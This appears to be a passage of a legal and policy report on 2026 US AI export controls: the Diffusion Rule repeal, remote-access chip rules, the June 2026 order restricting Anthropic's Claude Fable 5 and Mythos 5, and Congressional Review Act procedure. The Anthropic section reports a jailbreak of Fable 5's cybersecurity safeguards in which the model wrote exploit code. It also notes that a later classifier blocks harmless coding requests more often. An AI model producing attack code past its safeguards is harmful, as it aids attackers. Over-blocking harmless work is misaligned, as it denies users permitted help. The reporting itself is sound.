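The main new control covers remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the 2025 rule let an ordinary buyer receive each year without a licence. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

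The control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and decides other cases individually.

Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are subject to AI export controls unless they can show otherwise. The November rule also gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in a restricted country.

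The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists other deletions, including the national allocations, the exceptions for allied countries and small orders, and the programme for validated data centres.

But Morrison Foerster points out that the department kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule when it repealed the rest. The first is an exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips. The second is the worldwide reach of a provision that applies U.S. controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

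| Subject | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions | Three country groups restricted before 2025, plus five named countries |
| Quantity limits | Allocations for countries and validated companies | No national allocations |
| American companies abroad | Validated companies had to keep half their computing power at home | Exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters report |
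| Remote access | Buyers using the allied exception could not rent enough power to outsiders to train a controlled model | Licence for data centres supplying over 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | General control removed |
| Chips made abroad with U.S. technology | Worldwide reach | Worldwide reach kept |

The 2025 rule was meant to control how much AI computing power each country could build up, whereas the November rule focuses on China's access to that power. A company in Poland, for example, fell under the 2025 limits although Poland is a U.S. ally. Under the November rule, such a company generally needs no licence unless it has a parent in a restricted country or supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

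For frontier developers, the more important change is the end of the general control on model weights. The department can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but developers no longer face a published threshold above which they need a licence.

### What courts require when an agency reverses a rule

An agency that repeals an ordinary rule must justify the repeal and follow the right procedure. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that a repeal must meet the same standard of reasoned explanation as a new rule. It rejected the administration's repeal because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

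Agencies can still change their policies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the court upheld a stricter policy on isolated swearing in broadcasts, ruling that an agency does not have to prove its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It needs a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

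In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to end a programme that let about 700,000 people who had been brought to the United States as children work and protected them from deportation. The court accepted that the department could end the programme, but found that it had not properly considered how people had come to rely on it, or whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. The Obama administration had created the programme by memorandum, without notice and comment, so even a policy issued that easily can be hard to withdraw.

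If these cases had applied to the Diffusion Rule, the bureau would have had to explain why it no longer considered a worldwide licence necessary for national security, as it had found in January 2025. Reliance would have been a weaker obstacle, because few businesses had time to organise around the rule before the government stopped supporting it.

### How often deregulation loses in court

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, tracked court challenges to the first Trump administration's deregulation and other agency policies. In nearly four-fifths of roughly 250 cases, a court ruled against the agency or the agency withdrew its action after someone sued.

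That is a much worse record than usual. Barbash and Paul reported in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that the government normally wins about 70% of such cases. They counted at least 63 rulings against the Trump administration in its first two years, and about two-thirds of the cases involved alleged violations of the Administrative Procedure Act.

The one-in-five survival rate covers only actions that someone challenged, and opponents tend to sue where they expect to win, so it does not apply to a typical repeal. The institute also included policies that were not deregulation, such as immigration measures, and counted voluntary withdrawals as defeats. An agency that loses can often try again with better reasons. Still, the record shows that judicial review can be a serious obstacle to a hurried repeal, especially when the agency skips steps or explains itself poorly.

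### Why non-enforcement is harder to challenge

Courts are much less willing to review a decision not to enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such refusals. An agency must decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and judges are poorly placed to review that choice.

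Congress can override the presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its legal responsibilities. Some lower courts have been more willing to review general policies than individual decisions. The May 2025 announcement was a general policy covering an entire rule, so if that rule had been an ordinary regulation, opponents would have had a better argument than the prisoners in *Heckler*.

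They would also have needed standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines that narrowed immigration arrests. It is hard to identify who could have sued over the non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule. Chip companies benefited from it, and a member of the public worried about the spread of dangerous AI would have struggled to show a personal injury.

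Once the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, nobody else could enforce it. GAO notes that the department has exclusive responsibility for investigating export control violations and enforcing the controls. By contrast, some environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters when the government does not.

For ordinary rules, this gives agencies a reason to prefer non-enforcement to a formal suspension. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's 90-day suspension of limits on methane leaks because the agency lacked authority to suspend the rule in that way. If the agency had simply stopped bringing cases, opponents would have found it much harder to challenge that decision in court. But a formal suspension protects companies more clearly, since the duty stops applying for a time.

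### Why export rules are quick to issue and quick to repeal

Most of these constraints do not apply to export controls, which are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice and comment and on judicial review. Challengers normally use that act to bring arguments based on *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Regents*, so the exemption from judicial review means that a weak explanation would not normally be enough to defeat the repeal. They could still argue that the bureau had violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers.

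The exemption makes rules as easy to repeal as to issue. It allowed the Biden administration to put the Diffusion Rule into force a week before leaving office, without first publishing a proposal, and the Trump administration to repeal it on the day it published the November rule. An agency without the exemption would usually have needed months of notice and comment, and might then have had to defend its reasons in court.

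The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended another export rule after only 41 days. On 30 September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change for one year from 10 November. In November 2026 the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau cited the exemption as its reason for acting without notice and comment.

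The bureau could therefore have formally suspended or repealed the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so the law does not explain the eighteen-month delay. A more likely explanation is that officials had not agreed on a replacement, and the non-enforcement policy already gave the administration most of what a repeal would have achieved. The withdrawn draft of early 2026 fits this explanation, though the bureau may have had other reasons to wait.

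The exemption also lets the bureau depart from positions that companies have relied on for years. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres could sign contracts with Chinese customers on that basis. The November 2026 rule sharply restricted such contracts, and existing providers had only 90 days to get a licence. An agency without the exemption would have had to show a court that it had taken the providers' reliance on its earlier advice seriously.

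The new control may be open to a different challenge. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group supporting the proposed Remote Access Security Act, argued in June that the bureau had no authority to require licences for remote access. The November rule partly avoids this problem by regulating the export or transfer of the chips instead of the cloud service. A data centre operator could still argue that the bureau lacks authority to require a licence for chips that the operator already owns and is not moving.

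A later administration could drop the November controls as easily as this one dropped the Diffusion Rule, beginning with a press release. It could also bring the Diffusion Rule back. Congress never disapproved the rule, so the reissue bar does not apply, and the bureau could publish a new version with immediate effect. The bureau would have to update the allocations, which ran only to 2027. It would also have to persuade the allies and chip companies that protested against the original, and their opposition may be a bigger obstacle than any legal procedure.

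## The June 2026 export control order to Anthropic

While the AI Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, the Commerce Department used the export control act to restrict two AI models already on the market. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The federal government had never restricted a released AI model so severely. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

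### How an is-informed letter works

The order took the form of an is-informed letter, which immediately binds a single company. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government does not publish the letters, and they often precede a public restriction on the same subject.

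The bureau can also send a letter with little consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

### The letter of 12 June

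Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and their report reached the government.

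The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it required an individually approved licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports". Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too.

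Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lutnick did cite a general risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but he did not give the facts behind it.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

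Section 4817 of the U.S. Code covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

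The reference to subsection (a) could be a problem for the government, because that subsection's identification process must include a notice and comment period. The models had been public for three days, which left no time for comments. The department would have to show either that it had already identified a broader category of technology that includes the models, or that it can impose an interim control before the identification is complete.

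Section 744.22(b) allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to inform a company individually that it needs a licence. The bureau can do this if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in a listed country, such as China, Russia, Belarus or Venezuela.

Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for this fear. But it finds no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, so that a user in Canada needed the same permission as a user in China.

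### Is remote use of a model an export?

People used Fable 5 by sending requests to a server and getting answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Dangerous outputs arguably fit too, because the law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Controlling access to the model is hardest to justify, since most people who use a general-purpose model never ask for such instructions.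 Even the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify the items for which the models were supposed to be necessary.

The bureau's past advice also supported the opposite view. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) left cloud computing services uncontrolled because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, and it did not require providers to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011, the bureau advised that cloud providers did not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the bureau concluded that "there is no export of software" when foreign customers use a program on an American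 server without downloading it.

These opinions weaken the government's case but don't defeat it. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, whereas people who use Fable 5 are using Anthropic's technology. The 2014 opinion is closer to this case, but in it the bureau added that "there may be export of technology in this context". The department could argue that a model that writes attack code for a foreign user transfers technology in a way that an online spreadsheet does not. That would be a reasonable argument for controlling some of the model's answers, but a poor one for requiring a licence before a foreigner can use the model for tasks such as translating a letter.

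Opponents of the order also cited the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt.

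Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to export control law being designed for things that cross borders. When a model is hosted, the technology stays in the country and only the use of its capabilities crosses the border.

### What the two sides said had happened

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Kessler told the House committee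 that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

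Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account that was slightly less favourable to the company. The first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

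If those tests are right, shutting off Fable 5 denied attackers little. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models it used, and some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its evaluation, so nobody outside can check whether officials knew of something worse. Anthropic's tests also don't address the separate complaint that the company had dismissed the warning.

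### From partial exemption to withdrawal

The two sides negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a licence, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

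In a third letter on 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that the two models no longer needed an export licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The waiver of the licence requirement on 26 June covered only some users of one model, and the requirement was withdrawn completely on 30 June. S&P Global later described the restriction as "partially reversed", which is accurate for the second letter but not the third.

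The difference between withdrawing the requirement and waiving it matters less here than it would for an ordinary rule. If the department had waived the requirement for everyone, it could have restored it by cancelling the waiver. Now it needs a new letter, which it can write in a day. Lutnick expressly kept open the possibility of "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

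Anthropic had made three such commitments: to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also promised to give officials expanded access to important new models before release and to supply computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the order, objects that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

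The order formally ended, but some of its practical effects remained. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners would receive Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

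### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users.

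Legion LegalTech's complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion had few other arguments available because the act shields export decisions from most of the usual grounds for judicial review.

Legion dropped the suit after the models became available again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports the dismissal and mentions no ruling on the merits. Lutnick had already withdrawn the order, so a judge had nothing left to vacate. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that ended too quickly for review, but Legion would have had to show that it was likely to face the same treatment again.

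An order this short is hard to test in court. A later Commerce Secretary can cite June 2026 as a time when the department controlled remote access to a model and the developer complied. The next developer can reply that no court has approved the legal theory and that the bureau's contrary opinions were still on its website at the end of June.

### Is speed the point?

Supporters of the order can argue that an emergency power is supposed to work this way. If a released model were helping criminals break into banks, the government could not spend months collecting comments before acting. Quick reversal also helps, because a mistaken order that lasts 18 days does less harm than one that takes a year to repeal. Kessler defended the June order partly as a warning to other developers, who now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

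This is a good argument for letting the department act before it explains, but the department should still explain. It could have sent the letter on 12 June and, once the immediate danger had passed, published the level of capability or the kind of safeguard failure that would lead it to act again. Mayer Brown suggests that one way to do this is for the bureau to put models above stated technical limits into a holding category that its control list already has for new items. That would have turned an emergency order into a rule that other developers could read and follow, much as earlier letters about chips often led to public restrictions.

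The department has not done so, and the threshold for voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is classified. A developer preparing a release knows that the department may stop it within a day, but not which abilities or flaws would lead the department to act.

The lack of a standard may also make the tool less effective in an emergency. The government learned of the jailbreak because a company reported it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the order could make AI companies less open with officials. The order was also broad enough to hinder Anthropic's work on a fix, because for two weeks of that work its foreign researchers could not lawfully use either model without a licence.

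## Disapproval of rules by Congress under the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress void an agency's rule by a simple majority in each chamber, if the president signs the resolution. It covers most general rules, including export controls that the Commerce Department issues without notice and comment. A disapproved rule loses all legal force, and the agency cannot reissue it in "substantially the same form" unless a new law authorises it. Congress has never disapproved a rule aimed at frontier AI. In May 2026, GAO decided that the Commerce Department's policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Congress could disapprove.

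### How a disapproval works

An agency must send each new rule to the House, the Senate and GAO before the rule can take effect. The time limits for disapproving the rule start to run once Congress has received it and the agency has published it. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026) sets out these limits. Members have 60 calendar days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, excluding any long adjournments that both chambers have agreed to. The Senate has 60 days of session to act on the resolution under a fast-track procedure. Those 60 days usually span about four months because the Senate does not meet every day.

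After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution away from a hostile committee, and a simple majority can then bring it to a final vote. The act limits Senate debate to ten hours and forbids amendments, so senators must accept or reject the whole rule. The House has no such fast track, but a majority can pass the resolution under its normal rules.

The president can veto the resolution like any bill. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that presidents are very unlikely to sign a disapproval of their own administration's rule. Most successful disapprovals therefore come just after a change of president, when the new president's party also controls both chambers.

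If a disapproved rule has already taken effect, the law treats it as though it never had. Courts have little power to review a disapproval, because the act exempts any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it from judicial review. A federal appeals court still considered a constitutional challenge to a disapproval in 2019, but rejected it. Another appeals court held in 2020 that a private group could not sue over an agency's failure to submit a rule to Congress.

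### Forty-two disapprovals by the end of 2025

George W. Bush signed the first disapproval resolution in 2001, against a Clinton administration rule on workplace injuries from repetitive or awkward movements. No president signed another until 2017. Presidents had signed 20 before 2025, and Donald Trump signed 22 more that year, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

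| Period | Passed by Congress | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| 2021–2024 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 2025 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

Congress has not overridden any of the 17 vetoes. Trump signed 38 of the 42 successful resolutions, over two terms.

The total may have risen since. In February 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on a Biden-era ban on new mining near Minnesota's Boundary Waters wilderness, according to *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026). In August, Representative Vince Fong introduced a resolution against a federal decision on California's pollution rules for ships in port (LegiList, *HJRES 210*, 2026). A Senate resolution on the same decision was on the floor schedule for 2 December, according to Newsroom America.

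### Land plans and California waivers

Thirteen of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 followed the usual pattern. The Biden administration had submitted the rules late in its term, and the next Congress voided them within the time limits. The other nine concerned decisions that the Biden administration had never submitted, because it did not consider them rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* describes how Congress came to disapprove those decisions. Its co-author Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviewed Biden's regulations, so the article partly defends his own record.

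Six of the nine were decisions by the Bureau of Land Management, mostly plans governing what people may do on large areas of federal land. Republicans asked GAO whether these decisions were rules, and GAO found that they were. The Senate then counted the Act's time limits from GAO's findings, although the oldest decision dated from 2022. A table in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists GAO findings as the route to disapproving a land plan in North Dakota and an oil and gas leasing programme in Alaska.

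The other three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government. The Environmental Protection Agency had granted one in 2023 and two in January 2025. After the change of president, the agency submitted all three to Congress. GAO had found in 2023 that one of the waivers was not a rule, and in March 2025 it applied the same reasoning to all of them. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed in April. On 21 May senators nonetheless decided through a series of procedural votes that the waivers were rules, and the next day they passed the resolutions. Trump signed them on 12 June, and California sued.

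Critics say the new approach leaves almost nothing safe from disapproval. Revesz and a co-author argue that Congress could now disapprove actions from as far back as 1996, and that the treatment of land plans casts doubt on every other plan that agencies never submitted, including those behind existing oil and gas leases. Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said the waiver votes made it possible for Congress to treat every past executive action as a rule. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform told Brugger that a creative majority could use the act to get around the filibuster.

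Defenders reply that agencies should have followed the law and submitted these decisions at the time. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, said wider use of the act keeps officials accountable to elected legislators. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate environment committee, expected cases like the waivers to be very rare. Senator Mike Lee argued that the land bureau could write new plans that took account of Congress's concerns.

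The defence is stronger for the land plans than for the waivers. The act requires agencies to submit every rule it covers and sets no deadline for disapproving a rule they never submitted. GAO also agreed that the plans were rules. For the waivers, both of Congress's advisers had said that the act did not apply, and the Senate overruled them by majority vote.

This matters for AI because much of the government's AI policy takes the form of guidance, which agencies often don't submit to Congress. A future administration could submit old AI guidance, or its allies could ask GAO to find that it is a rule, and the review periods would start years late. Orders to a single company are also less secure from disapproval than the act's text suggests. The act excludes rules aimed at named parties, such as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but Congress disapproved the California waivers even though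 the Environmental Protection Agency had regarded them as decisions about a single applicant. A president who disliked such a letter could have it withdrawn, but disapproval would add the bar on reissuing, which might make it harder for a later president to send a similar one.

### An AI rule issued in spring or autumn 2028

Congress has little time to review a rule that an agency submits late in a session. The act therefore restarts the review periods in the next session for any rule submitted during the lookback period, roughly the last 60 working days of a session. After a presidential election, this lets a new Congress and a new president overturn the previous administration's late rules.

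Suppose the Commerce Department issues a rule requiring developers to test frontier AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. In November 2028, a party that opposes the rule wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

If the department publishes and submits the rule on 17 April 2028, members have until about 16 June to introduce a resolution. The Senate can probably use the fast track until late summer or early autumn. If a resolution passes, the president whose administration wrote the rule will almost certainly veto it. By January 2029 the fast track will no longer be available. The new majority would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on an ordinary repeal bill, so it would probably leave the matter to the department, which could repeal the rule or stop enforcing it.

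If the department submits the same rule on 2 October 2028, it falls in the lookback period, and the law treats it as newly submitted on the 15th working day of the 2029 session. Based on the Congressional Research Service's estimates for 2026, members could introduce a resolution until about late March 2029, and the Senate could use the fast track until about late May. The new president would take office on 20 January, early enough to sign it. Opponents could void the rule with 51 votes in the Senate, and a later administration could not easily bring it back.

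The cutoff between the two cases would probably fall in mid-August 2028, but nobody can know the exact date in advance because the count runs backwards from the day Congress adjourns. The lookback period began on 16 August in 2024 and, by the Congressional Research Service's estimate, on 19 August in 2025. In 2016 it began on 13 June, because Congress met on fewer days later that year. The House and Senate parliamentarians make the final decision on the date. A department that finished its rule in April would be safe under any of these dates, but planning to finish in July would be risky.

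Most late rules survive. The Biden administration issued more than 100 major rules during its last lookback period that were not subject to court-ordered deadlines, and Congress disapproved only two of them. The Regulatory Review credits the White House review office, which held back rules that Congress was likely to target and hurried the most important ones through by early 2024. The Senate's limited time probably helped too. Rules that groups had sued to speed up fared worse. Courts had set deadlines for five of the 13 late rules that Congress voided in the usual way.

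The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers on 11 September 2024, almost four weeks into the lookback period. If the department had finished the rule that December, Congress could have disapproved it early in 2025. Because the department left the rule unfinished, Congress had nothing to disapprove, and the reissue bar does not prevent a later administration from proposing the same rule again.

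### What counts as "substantially the same"

The act does not define "substantially the same", and courts have said little about it. A broad reading would bar an agency from returning to the approach that Congress rejected, even with different details. A narrow reading would let the agency regulate the same subject if the new rule as a whole differs enough from the old one. The Institute for Policy Integrity, the think tank Revesz works with, argued for the narrow reading in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington.

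The best judicial guidance so far comes from *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the Sixth Circuit appeals court decided in August 2025. In 2017 Congress had disapproved a long set of privacy rules for internet providers, including a duty to report data breaches. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission issued a new rule on breach reporting alone. The majority upheld it because it was much narrower than the package Congress had rejected. A dissenting judge thought the commission had brought back part of a disapproved rule.

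The disagreement would matter for frontier AI. Suppose Congress disapproved a rule that required developers to test their models, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A later administration could probably issue a new rule requiring only incident reporting under the majority's approach, but not under the dissent's. If the disapproved rule had covered only incident reporting, even the majority's approach would leave little room for a second attempt.

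Agencies have seldom tested the bar by issuing a new rule on the same subject as a disapproved one. In the best-known case, a 2010 statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Congress disapproved the commission's rule in February 2017 but left the statute in place, so the commission still had to write one. Its new version, issued in December 2020, let companies report payments in larger groupings and exempted more small firms.

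The Labor Department also replaced a disapproved rule. Its 2016 rule listed the occupations in which states could require drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. Congress disapproved the rule in 2017 because Republicans thought it too restrictive, and in 2019 the department issued a new one that gave states more freedom.

These two cases show that an agency can return to a subject after a disapproval, but they are weak evidence on whether it can restore what Congress rejected. In both, an administration of the party that had voted for the disapproval wrote the new rule and changed policy in the direction that party wanted. The breach-reporting rule is better evidence, because a commission led by the other party brought back part of a rule it still supported. However, only one court has ruled on that attempt, and its judges were divided.

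A disapproval can also leave a statutory programme without workable rules. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* gives the example of a charge on methane emissions that Congress had created in the Inflation Reduction Act. In 2025 Congress disapproved the rule that put the charge into practice. The same could happen to an AI statute that directed an agency to write the testing requirements. Congress could void those requirements with 51 votes in the Senate, while repealing the statute would usually need 60.

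### Why a disapproval can outlast the rule

The bar on reissuing a disapproved rule has no expiry date, even if the rule was in force for only a few weeks or never took effect. Congress can lift the bar only by passing a later law that specifically authorises the new version. Supporters need 60 Senate votes to pass that law, although opponents needed only a simple majority to void the rule.

The bar on reissuing a disapproved rule in substantially the same form can also discourage an agency from writing a new one. In the quarter-century since Congress disapproved the workplace injury rule, the Labor Department has not issued another general standard on the subject. Political opposition and the cost of the rule explain some of this, but officials also have to consider that a judge could strike down years of work for being too similar to the old rule. A disapproval may therefore weaken an agency's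 existing authority over AI, even though the statute that grants it stays the same.

### GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion Rule

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO whether the Commerce Department's press release of 13 May 2025 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In its decision of 12 May 2026 (B-337935), GAO considered the department's plan to repeal the Diffusion Rule separately from its policy of not enforcing the rule in the meantime.

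GAO found that Congress could not yet review the planned repeal. The department had only begun the process, so Congress had no final action to disapprove.

The non-enforcement policy met the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which the Congressional Review Act uses. It applied to every company the Diffusion Rule covered, set out how the department would act from then on, and changed government policy.

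The department also objected that the policy was not final, citing a court decision about when private parties can sue an agency. GAO replied that the test for private lawsuits does not determine what Congress may review. GAO also found nothing provisional about the policy, because the department had told its officials not to enforce the rule and had not issued the policy as a draft or asked for comments.

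The department also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. This raised the hardest question in the case, which was whether the instruction fell under the act's exclusion for rules about an agency's own procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO accepted that an instruction to enforcement staff was partly procedural. But it found that the instruction in effect suspended the Diffusion Rule's requirements for licences and reports, and so substantially affected companies. The department had itself supported this finding by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

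GAO had to explain why the Diffusion Rule policy differed from several actions it had reviewed earlier. In 2018 it had found that the act did not cover a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, because the memorandum changed how the department used its prosecutors but not immigration law. In January 2024 it had found that the act did not cover a 12-month period in which the Education Department would not penalise people for missing student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money, and interest kept building up. GAO thought the Diffusion Rule policy was closer to a credit union regulator's decision to stop requiring reports on overdraft fees, which GAO had classified as a rule in January 2026.

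The student loan decision is the hardest to reconcile with GAO's reasoning, because chip exporters still legally needed licences, just as borrowers still owed payments. GAO answers that the loan policy temporarily delayed penalties, while the Commerce Department was acting as if the rule had already gone. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how long and how completely an agency stops enforcing a rule. If a department announced a one-year pause in penalties under an AI testing rule and said that the duty still applied, it would have a better argument that its policy fell outside the act.

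### What the Senate did after 18 May 2026

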